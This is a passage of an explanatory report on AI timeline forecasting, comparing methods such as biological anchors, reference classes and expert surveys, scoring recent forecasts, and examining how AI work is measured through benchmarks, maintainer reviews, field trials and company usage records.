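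A rough calculation shows how much this error mattered. Alexander puts the distance that Cotra's model had to cover at about twelve factors of ten. If available computation, adjusted for better algorithms, grows at a constant rate from 2020, the dates are:

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Year reached |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.5-fold | 2050 |
| Cotra's, with the 16-month halving time left as it was | 3.1-fold | 2044 |
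| Cotra's, with the later estimate for algorithms | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
| Later estimates for everything | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

This is cruder than Cotra's model, in which budgets rise especially fast before 2025. But it supports Alexander's claim that correcting only her estimate of algorithmic progress would have brought her forecast close to current ones, since that correction accounts for 14 of the 18 years between the first row and the last.

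Critics at the time mostly attacked the comparisons with biology. Alexander thinks these comparisons mattered little, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel, and keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the answer. He is right about the average, but the choice mattered to anyone who trusted only one model, since at Cotra's growth rate the models with the slowest and quickest feedback differ by more than 12 years.

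Researchers have also revised the formula for training data. Commenters on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) pointed out that, according to newer experiments, data should grow in proportion to a model's size, so α should be 1 instead of 0.8. For a brain-sized model, that means more data and a later date. But one commenter argued that a much smaller model might be enough. Animals can't easily get more experience, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with plenty of data.

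In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson built a successor to Cotra's model that added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development before it can do everything. His model relies far more on what present systems can do, because it needs an estimate of how much work AI can already automate. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) put newer figures into the model. Faster growth in computation and algorithms moved the model's date for automating the whole economy from 2040 to late 2034. Separately, assuming that the AI of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and development was enough on its own to move the date from 2040 to 2032.

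So a guess about present ability changed the forecast more than several years of trend data did. Crox says the figure is hard to ground in evidence and treats anything from 1% to 10% as reasonable. With both changes, his average date across a range of scenarios is about 2030. Many current forecasts agree, but this is only weak support for any of them, because the other forecasters have seen the same trends and models.

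Karnofsky defended Cotra's method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, while accepting most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Epoch AI gives a reason to read her date as a rough upper limit, which is that training one enormous model is a brute-force approach and somebody may find a more efficient one. Nothing since 2020 counts against that reading. But the model was a poor guide to whether transformative AI might arrive early, because it gave less than a 10% chance to dates that are now near the middle of the debate. Alexander quotes the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, who thought the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as algorithmic progress.

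### Reference classes and the burden of proof

A reference class is a set of similar cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability. Most start-ups fail, for example, so a founder who expects to build the next Google needs unusually good evidence. Karnofsky applied this reasoning to AI in 2021. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. Many people at first thought this forecast was too wild to believe without extraordinary arguments, and he asked which reference class would justify that reaction.

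One candidate is the record of attempts to build AI. Imagine someone who went into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and who hears once a year how much effort people have put in and whether they have succeeded. The simplest rule for such cases goes back to an old puzzle about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. After N years without success, the chance of success within the next m years is

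m / (N + m + 1)

Applied in 2021, after 65 years of failure, this method gives about a 19% chance of success by 2036. If there had been 2,000 years of failure, it would give less than 1%. A report that Karnofsky cites adapts the method to AI and gets lower figures, with best guesses of 8% by 2036 (with a range of 1% to 18%), 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

This is about as close as possible to forecasting AI without judging what current systems can do, since the person in isolation learns only that nobody has succeeded yet. The starting date matters less than one might expect, because even if people have in some sense been trying since the beginning of civilisation, most of the computation and a large part of the research time will fall in the coming decades.

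The starting probability determines how strong the other evidence must be. Raising 8% to 50% takes evidence that is about 12 times as likely if transformative AI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. If the starting probability were one in a thousand, the evidence would have to be about a thousand times as likely. Karnofsky argues that the required ratio is closer to 12 than to a thousand, so careful estimates can be strong enough evidence even if they involve guesswork.

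His claim that this may be the most important century in history faces a harsher reference class. There have been hundreds or thousands of centuries, and most of them can't be the most important. Even after allowing for how unusual the present is, he gets a starting probability of about one in a thousand, roughly a hundredth of his own estimate. He therefore accepts a real burden of proof, because the claim goes well beyond forecasting a date for AI.

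Economic history is harder to interpret. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and a jump to 30% or more would break that pattern. But over thousands of years growth has mostly sped up, and one projection of that trend reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. Another report that Karnofsky cites concludes that both explosive growth and stagnation are plausible. He thought the steady growth of recent centuries was a good reason to doubt, particularly, forecasts that transformative AI will arrive by 2036. Many of the most discussed forecasts now fall in that range.

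Forecasters can use reference classes to show that a forecast isn't absurd, but reference classes are little help in judging whether transformative AI is more likely to arrive in 2030 than in 2045. That judgment requires evidence about what has changed recently, and most of that evidence comes from AI systems themselves.

### Surveys and panels

The simplest method is to ask AI researchers for a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, reviews such surveys. In the 2023 edition of the largest one, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

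Employers may be slow to adopt new machines, but 69 years is a long time to keep paying people for work that machines do better. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question about the same milestone can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years. Someone who had worked out a forecast from computation or past trends would have little reason to move it by a decade because of the wording, so many respondents are probably giving an impression formed on the spot.

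Recent results seem to shape those impressions strongly. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* compares forecasts that people made before and after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024. One question was about FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. The previous best score was 2%, and o3 scored 24%. That was already higher than the median score that people who answered before the announcement had forecast for the end of 2025. People who answered afterwards forecast much higher scores.

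Panels are meant to produce more considered answers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. Over four months, they forecast catastrophic risks and discussed their reasons in four stages, with incentives to be accurate and to help others improve. Hadshar later compared the tournament's estimates with the inputs to Cotra's model. Forecasting computing prices, one of those inputs, is a sensible use of a panel because people can eventually check the forecasts whether or not transformative AI arrives.

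The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public in repeated waves. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave, in which panellists returned for the first time to a question from the opening wave of summer 2025. Repeating a question lets researchers distinguish changes of mind from the effects of different wording, which they can't do with one-off surveys.

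Even careful discussion doesn't produce agreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and have the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

### How recent forecasts have fared

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and writes a newsletter about AGI, compared his own forecasts and those of several groups with 18 months of results up to October 2026 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). By his scoring, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

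| Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most panellists | 80% time horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Todd | 80% time horizon of 6 hours by the end of 2026 | On course in October |
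| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earning $90bn a year by the end of 2026 | $100bn a year by July |
| AI 2027 | Largest AI company earning $38bn a year in September 2026 | Anthropic earning about $65bn |
| Most forecasters | No large effect on GDP or employment yet | Correct |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. He also misread low scores. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

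His second reason explains only part of the FrontierMath miss. Scores rose from 24% at the end of 2024 to about 41% at the end of 2025. An equal step along such a curve would have taken them to about 60% by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September, so progress on these problems had also sped up.

Forecasts over a single year have been more accurate than those that looked further ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. Forecasters were also about right on a test of AI research engineering. Their larger errors were again underestimates. They forecast 60% on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, against an actual 72.6%, and were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

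### The mathematics forecasts

The largest forecasting error was about famous open problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven problems for which a foundation offered a million dollars each in 2000.

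AI appears to have solved one of them, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Todd notes that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). The researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late.

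Respondents could have thought such a result possible in 2026 even though their median was 2054. But even Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given it only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having original insights, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be narrow.

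The gap may be wider in other fields than in mathematics, which suits current training methods unusually well because a computer can check a proof. The result is strong evidence that AI can produce original ideas. It is much weaker evidence about how soon AI will run a hospital well, because nobody can check that kind of work as easily.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI speeds up AI research so much that it becomes far more capable than people within a few years. Many readers thought the scenario far too aggressive. Todd reports that events have since moved at 70 to 90% of its pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts of the period.

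At that pace, an event the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen between about May 2028 and March 2029. This assumes the later part of the scenario holds up as well as the early part, which is doubtful. The later events depend on AI making research much faster, and the first 18 months were only a limited test of that.

The AI Futures Project made the 70 to 90% estimate in its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Combining many events into one pace involves a lot of judgement, and a group scoring its own scenario has an obvious interest in the result. The revenue figure is easier to check, and actual revenue was well ahead of the scenario. Todd also points out that the scenario described what the group thought was the most likely course of events. Their median dates were later, so they roughly expected a pace somewhat below 100%.

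### Forecasts that came too early

Forecasters have also expected too much. In a review that Karnofsky summarises, an Open Philanthropy researcher judged that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Karnofsky thinks expectations were probably too high in those years, but he doesn't accept the common story of one failed prediction after another. After 1973, few experts suggested human-level AI might come fairly soon, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

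Self-driving cars are a more recent example. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in robotaxis in June 2025, in one city, with an employee in each car. Prototypes had been driving well on ordinary roads for years, but a taxi without a driver also has to cope with rare and dangerous situations, which takes far more reliability than a good demonstration. Musk misjudged the reliability required at least as much as the rate of progress.

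Forecasts by leaders of AI companies have been less far off in the past 18 months. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. If the same ratio applied to longer forecasts, "two years" would mean two to six years, but nobody has enough results to test that.

An older study that Open Philanthropy published examined an AI forecasting tournament with cash prizes on the prediction site Metaculus. It found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computation, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures. These results could have been used to support both the view that AI is improving faster than expected and the view that its effects are overhyped.

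AI has had no large effects on GDP or employment so far, as Todd and most other forecasters expected. Anyone who thought that models able to prove famous theorems would already have transformed the economy was wrong. Even $100bn a year in company revenue is only about a thousandth of world output, so revenue can beat every forecast for some time before AI visibly affects economic growth.

### What 18 months can show about decades

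The misses in Todd's table are less independent than they look. Someone who predicted in 2025 that the faster trend would fade was likely to forecast too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons. Those misses are closer to one mistaken judgement than to several, and a slowdown in 2027 could make the same person's forecasts too high on everything.

Suppose a forecaster thinks in early 2025 that transformative AI is 20 years away, and then progress that she expected to take 18 months takes nine. If AI keeps moving at twice the pace she expected, the remaining 18 and a half years of progress will take a little over nine years, but if it now slows to the pace she expected, they will take the full 18 and a half. Both dates fit what she has seen, though they are more than nine years apart, and choosing between them requires a view about why progress was fast.

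The forecasts that people can score after 18 months are also unrepresentative, because they are mostly about benchmarks and revenue, which are easy to measure. Many long-run forecasts differ most on how good AI must be to transform an economy, and nobody can score those estimates yet. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to establish whose probabilities deserve trust.

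Todd also has a stake in the answer. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious vindicates him. He also chose which forecasts to score, and scored some of his own earlier predictions informally. But he reports his worst misses, and other people can check most of his figures.

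Longer records are rare. In 2016, 352 AI experts predicted when AI would reach 32 specific milestones, from writing school essays to folding laundry. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers about six years later, after ChatGPT's release, and judged that overall they had got the pace of progress "just right". The 2054 estimate for famous mathematics problems came from a later survey in the same series.

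## How the quality of AI work is measured

Forecasting from AI's current abilities requires a way to judge AI work. Researchers judge it in four main ways, which the table lists from the furthest from real use to the closest.

| Method | What goes in | Who or what judges | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic scoring | Fixed tasks with tests or known answers | A program | Share of tasks passed |
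| Expert review | Finished work on realistic jobs | People who do that job | Share accepted, or rated at least as good as human work |
| Field trial | Workers' own tasks, with AI allowed or forbidden at random | A clock | Change in working time |
| Records of use | Whatever staff hand to agents | Usually another AI model | Share of requests completed |

The tasks lower in the table look more like paid work, but it is harder to repeat the measurement on a new model and to tell what caused the result.

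### Automatic scoring

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. For each problem, an agent receives a description and a copy of the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code. A program then runs tests on the change, and the agent's score is the share of problems on which its change passes. The Decoder notes that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cite these scores to show their models' progress.

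Automatic scoring is quick, cheap and the same for every model, but the tests cover only what their writers thought to check. In a real project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it. METR (2026) therefore asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review changes that AI had written.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which covered 95 problems and came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. METR included the other 31 to find out whether the tests were also rejecting good work. It mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, and did not tell the maintainers which were which.

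The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all were already part of the project. Reviewers differ in taste, so METR counted 68% as a score of 100%. On this scale, a model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even so, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Across all the problems, including those on which the agents failed the tests, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than the program's. Without the adjustment for human changes, the gap would have been 35 points. A study without human work for comparison would have attributed to AI much of what was due to strictness or disagreement among reviewers.

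Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or verbose. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. Claude Opus 4 got barely more changes past the maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were less serious because the code worked and was only badly written. A forecaster who looked only at the share of accepted changes would have missed this improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality.

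METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the program's. But the difference shrinks to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, if the comparison includes only models that were the best available at their release. In one of the three projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster. The study is therefore good evidence that test scores overstated how capable these models were, but weak evidence that they overstated how fast models were improving.

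Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human programmer would usually revise a change after a reviewer's comments, so METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems. In other ways, the study favored the agents. The maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests, and the tasks were small. People had solved them by changing about 17 lines of code on average.

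Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's review of faults in coding benchmarks found that developers of real projects can write tests that check for one specific solution, so an agent that solves the problem another way may fail. This was rare in METR's sample, where the tests had rejected acceptable work on only one of the 27 problems METR checked. But people had already screened SWE-bench Verified for such tests, so other benchmarks may be worse.

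### Expert comparison on realistic jobs

OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, extends expert review to other professions. It has 1,320 tasks, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. Another expert in the same occupation then compares the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. In the first results, the best model won or tied in just under half of the comparisons. By December 2025, OpenAI reported that its GPT-5.2 model won or tied in about 71%.

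The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. It tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, video and game design. Evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. In the first results, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects.

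These scores are too old to show how good AI is at the end of 2026, but comparing them still shows that it can be misleading to generalize from one test to all professional work. Within about a month of each other, one set of experts found AI work on GDPval tasks at least as good as a professional's nearly half the time, and another found AI work on the freelance projects acceptable one time in 40. The main difference was in the jobs. GDPval tasks come with the necessary documents and clear instructions, and most of them end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides. The freelance projects took people about four times as long on average, and many involved sound, moving images or 3D models.

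A win rate also doesn't show how bad the losses are. An AI accountant that matched a professional on nine sets of accounts but invented the figures in the tenth would score 90%, yet no client would keep it. Graders may also miss some faults because they compare finished files without having to use them. METR suspects that the lesson of its maintainer study also applies to GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval graded by an AI model.

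Scientific research is harder to grade, because the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences, where reviewers don't know who wrote them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how unreliable such reviewing is. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. AI can also produce papers easily, so a developer can submit many and announce only the ones that get in.

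Kirgis and colleagues tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so it couldn't look up the answers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and internet access. The teams who wrote the two papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

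The agents did all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the research questions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers complained that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason, and that the papers' conclusions didn't follow from the evidence.

The agents began by proposing lines of research much like those the human teams had followed, but abandoned them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Other AI models reviewed the drafts throughout and never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to what they already had. They finished with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's length limit.

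The study is small and has some obvious risks of bias. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by two of the researchers, acknowledges that the two are known for a particular position in the debate about AI improving itself. They recruited collaborators who didn't all share that position, and some of them still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just couldn't use criticism.

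Bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections, though, because the AI reviewers had raised many of the same objections as the human ones. It is harder to know how far the result generalises, because the agents worked on only two research questions and stronger models have come out since. The agents used Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model with a general-purpose program for running agents. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software, they saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of program was probably not the main cause.

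The shadow evaluation also shows that the same work can support opposite judgements of AI, depending on the criterion. A benchmark of research engineering would have scored the agents highly for running experiments unaided for six days, but the reviewers were judging whether the experiments were worth running.

### Field trials

Expert reviewers can judge whether AI work is good, but not whether it saved time. Correcting a flawed draft can take longer than writing a good one from scratch. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to measure whether AI saved time for experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use, then compared how long the two groups of tasks took.

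In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing the work they still believed it had made them 20% faster. The best models at the time could solve 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR says its later study of maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, because much of the code that passed the tests would still have needed work.

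A trial like this measures something an employer cares about, and random assignment means that the tasks done with AI are not systematically easier than the others. But it is also slow, and by the time METR had results, the tools had changed. METR therefore began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial.

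| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers its new figures unreliable. They suggest that AI went from slowing programmers down to speeding them up slightly, but the intervals for both later estimates include no effect. Many programmers refused to take part this time because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50% said they were holding back some tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

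Suppose a programmer has five tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and a sixth that takes 20 hours without AI and two hours with it. With AI, her total time falls from 40 hours to 22, a saving of 45%. If she keeps the sixth task out of the trial, the researchers will find that AI saves her no time.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the real benefit. The drop in pay from $150 an hour in the first trial to $50 in the second also contributed to the refusals. Other problems were less serious but hard to correct. Some programmers were less likely to finish tasks without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. Some worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some also produced work of different quality with AI, with more or less documentation and testing,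 and completion times don't measure that difference.

The refusals show that programmers valued AI, but they don't prove it had become useful, because the programmers in the first trial also believed AI helped them and were wrong. METR concluded from its interviews that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it has only very weak evidence of how much.

Changing the trial's design would solve some problems and make others worse. METR could give each programmer AI for all tasks or for none, so that nobody could hold back tasks they wanted to do with AI, but even more people would then refuse to join. It could set the tasks itself, but they would be less like people's real work. Shorter trials with higher pay might keep more people in. As AI becomes more useful, it will be harder to find anyone willing to work without it, so such trials may work worst when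 AI's effect is largest.

### Records of real use

A company that uses agents every day can study the results without asking anyone to stop using them. OpenAI published two such studies of its own research staff in 2026. One of them, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), used an AI model to read records of agents' work and judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed to do them.

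The tasks in one group take between four and eight hours of human time, as in METR's time horizons, but Fortune (2026) described the hours as the time agents took.

In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July. But people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks in the group of four to eight hours. The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle *The jagged frontier* and concentrates on unassisted success, which means that the agent completed a delegated task without a human stepping in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results:

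| Task | Period | Unassisted success |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four human hours | March 2026 | 23% |
| Two to four human hours | October 2026 | 46% |
| Four to eight human hours | March 2026 | 13% |
| Four to eight human hours | October 2026 | 35% |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | August to mid-October 2026 | 79% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | August to mid-October 2026 | 25% |

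Agents may still have been useful for the 54% of tasks not counted in October's 46% figure. Some of those tasks may have needed only one correction from a person, who could have saved hours. Like a time horizon, the figure is an average, and the last two rows show how much it varies with the kind of work.

The rise from 23% to 46% is hard to interpret because, as OpenAI cautions, its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave agents. For example, if a company's agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving jobs, their overall success rate would be 36% when monitoring made up a fifth of the jobs staff delegated. If staff learned what agents are good at and monitoring grew to half of the jobs, the rate would rise to 52% without any improvement in the agents.

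The bias could also hide some of the improvement, because people who trust agents more may give them harder work. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who had asked for at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length, as OpenAI does, removes part of this problem, but two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 23% to 46% came from better agents and how much from better choices about what to delegate.

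The method of judging adds further uncertainty. In September, OpenAI excluded every task whose outcome its AI judge could not determine. If the judge could decide 60 tasks out of 100 and counted 30 successes, the reported rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 30% to 70%. The excluded tasks may well include those with unclear goals, where agents tend to do worst. OpenAI changed its method for the November report, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

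Other numbers in the reports measure activity. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, agents were running for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, eleven times as much as before. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, 62% more than in September. Both figures rise when an agent spends all night on a dead end, and the second also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model.

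OpenAI's interviews with researchers give some idea of the quality of the agents' work. The researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce some of the key training insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

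Yet in a survey of 101 people at the same organisation, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial is a reason to be careful with what people say about their own productivity. Still, people can consistently call much of an agent's output slop and refuse to work without it. A researcher who runs four agents at once and throws away three of the results may get much more done than without them, provided that checking the results is quick.

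OpenAI has an interest in appearing to make fast progress, and only OpenAI holds the records. But a company that only wanted to impress would be unlikely to have published a 25% success rate on code for serving its own models. The records also cover a much wider range of work than any benchmark, and Naam uses them, along with other company data, to calculate far shorter time horizons.

### One failure or one success

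People who argue about AI often rely on a single example, such as an agent that deleted a file or one that wrote a whole program overnight. Such examples are weak evidence, even if true.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of some kind of task fails on the first attempt more often than not. If each attempt were independent, it would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, so someone who saw it fail once would be wrong to conclude that it can't do the task. In practice, a model often fails at the same task in the same way every time, so repeating the task helps less than this calculation suggests. Five failures on one task may show only that this particular task is hard for the model.

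A failure also depends on the whole setup, which includes the model, instructions, tools, budget and feedback. In METR's study, the maintainers rejected first drafts that the agents hadn't been asked to revise. In the shadow evaluation, the agents left half of their money unspent, and a better program for managing them might have made them use it. To show that a model can't do something, a tester has to try hard to get it to succeed, using several setups and tasks, and still see it fail. The finding then applies only to that model.

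One success proves that a model can do a task at least sometimes, as long as nobody helped it and it hadn't seen the answer. That matters for forecasts, because an ability that appears once in 20 attempts may become routine in a later model. But an employer learns very little from one success. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a developer who shows only a successful attempt can make the model look excellent.

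A tester can't assume that an AI model which has done the hard part of a job will manage the rest, because AI abilities are jagged. People, by contrast, usually learn the easier skill first, so someone who can prove a difficult theorem can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring how uneven a model's abilities are.

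Establishing that a model is reliable takes many trials. A model that succeeds 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing ten tasks without a mistake, so ten successes in a row don't rule out a 10% failure rate. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester needs about 300 successes in a row, on tasks that represent the work the model will do.

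## The gap between test scores and usable work

In November 2026, the writer Ramez Naam compared the time horizons that forecasters infer from benchmarks with horizons he derived from OpenAI's and Google's internal records of the work their agents completed. At 80% success, the benchmark horizon was 33 times the OpenAI horizon and 41 times the Google horizon. He also found that the gap was growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario would predict.

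Naam attributes the gap to real work being messy, with unclear goals, missing context or no automatic way to check success. Test designers need tasks that a program can mark, so they tend to choose clear-cut ones. Naam doesn't blame them, and he credits METR with working on the problem. But he thinks forecasters should now rely on company records, which he says contradict forecasts that AI will do years of human work unaided by next year.

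A constant gap between test scores and usable work, even a huge one, delays a forecast by a fixed time, while a growing gap means that usable work is improving more slowly than test scores. There is much better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing.

### The two sides of the comparison

Naam's benchmark horizons are Epoch Capabilities Index scores converted into METR's hours. By this method, the best models had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which he says is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

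The 33-fold and 41-fold figures are lower because they come from comparing each company's records with benchmark results for the same models. If the internal horizons are still 12 and 9 minutes, the matched benchmark horizons are between 6 and 7 hours. That agrees well with METR's 27-hour horizon for 50% success, since an 80% horizon is often about a quarter as long. A benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours would be surprisingly long for 80% success, so the matched figures are better to use.

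The records contain only success rates, so an analyst has to estimate the 80% horizon from them. The analyst groups the tasks by how long a person would need, calculates the success rate for each group, fits a curve and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 80%. In OpenAI's October records, agents succeeded unassisted on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight. Both rates are far below 80%, so the 80% horizon must be much shorter than two hours, though how much shorter depends on the shape of the curve.

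### A constant rate of failure

The simplest curve comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposed that a long task is a chain of small steps, that failing any step ruins the whole task, and that the risk of failure is the same for every minute of human working time. An agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

p = 0.5^(t / h)

As in METR's curve, p is the chance of success, t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

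The model gives a horizon for any level of reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, the results are:

| Reliability required | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.322 | 8.7 hours | 6 months |
| 90% | 0.152 | 4.1 hours | 10 months |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 23 minutes | 22 months |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 2.3 minutes | 34 months |

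The extra wait is the time between when the agent can do a task of a given length half the time and when it can do that task at the stricter standard.

Ord found that his curve, which has one adjustable number, fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes.

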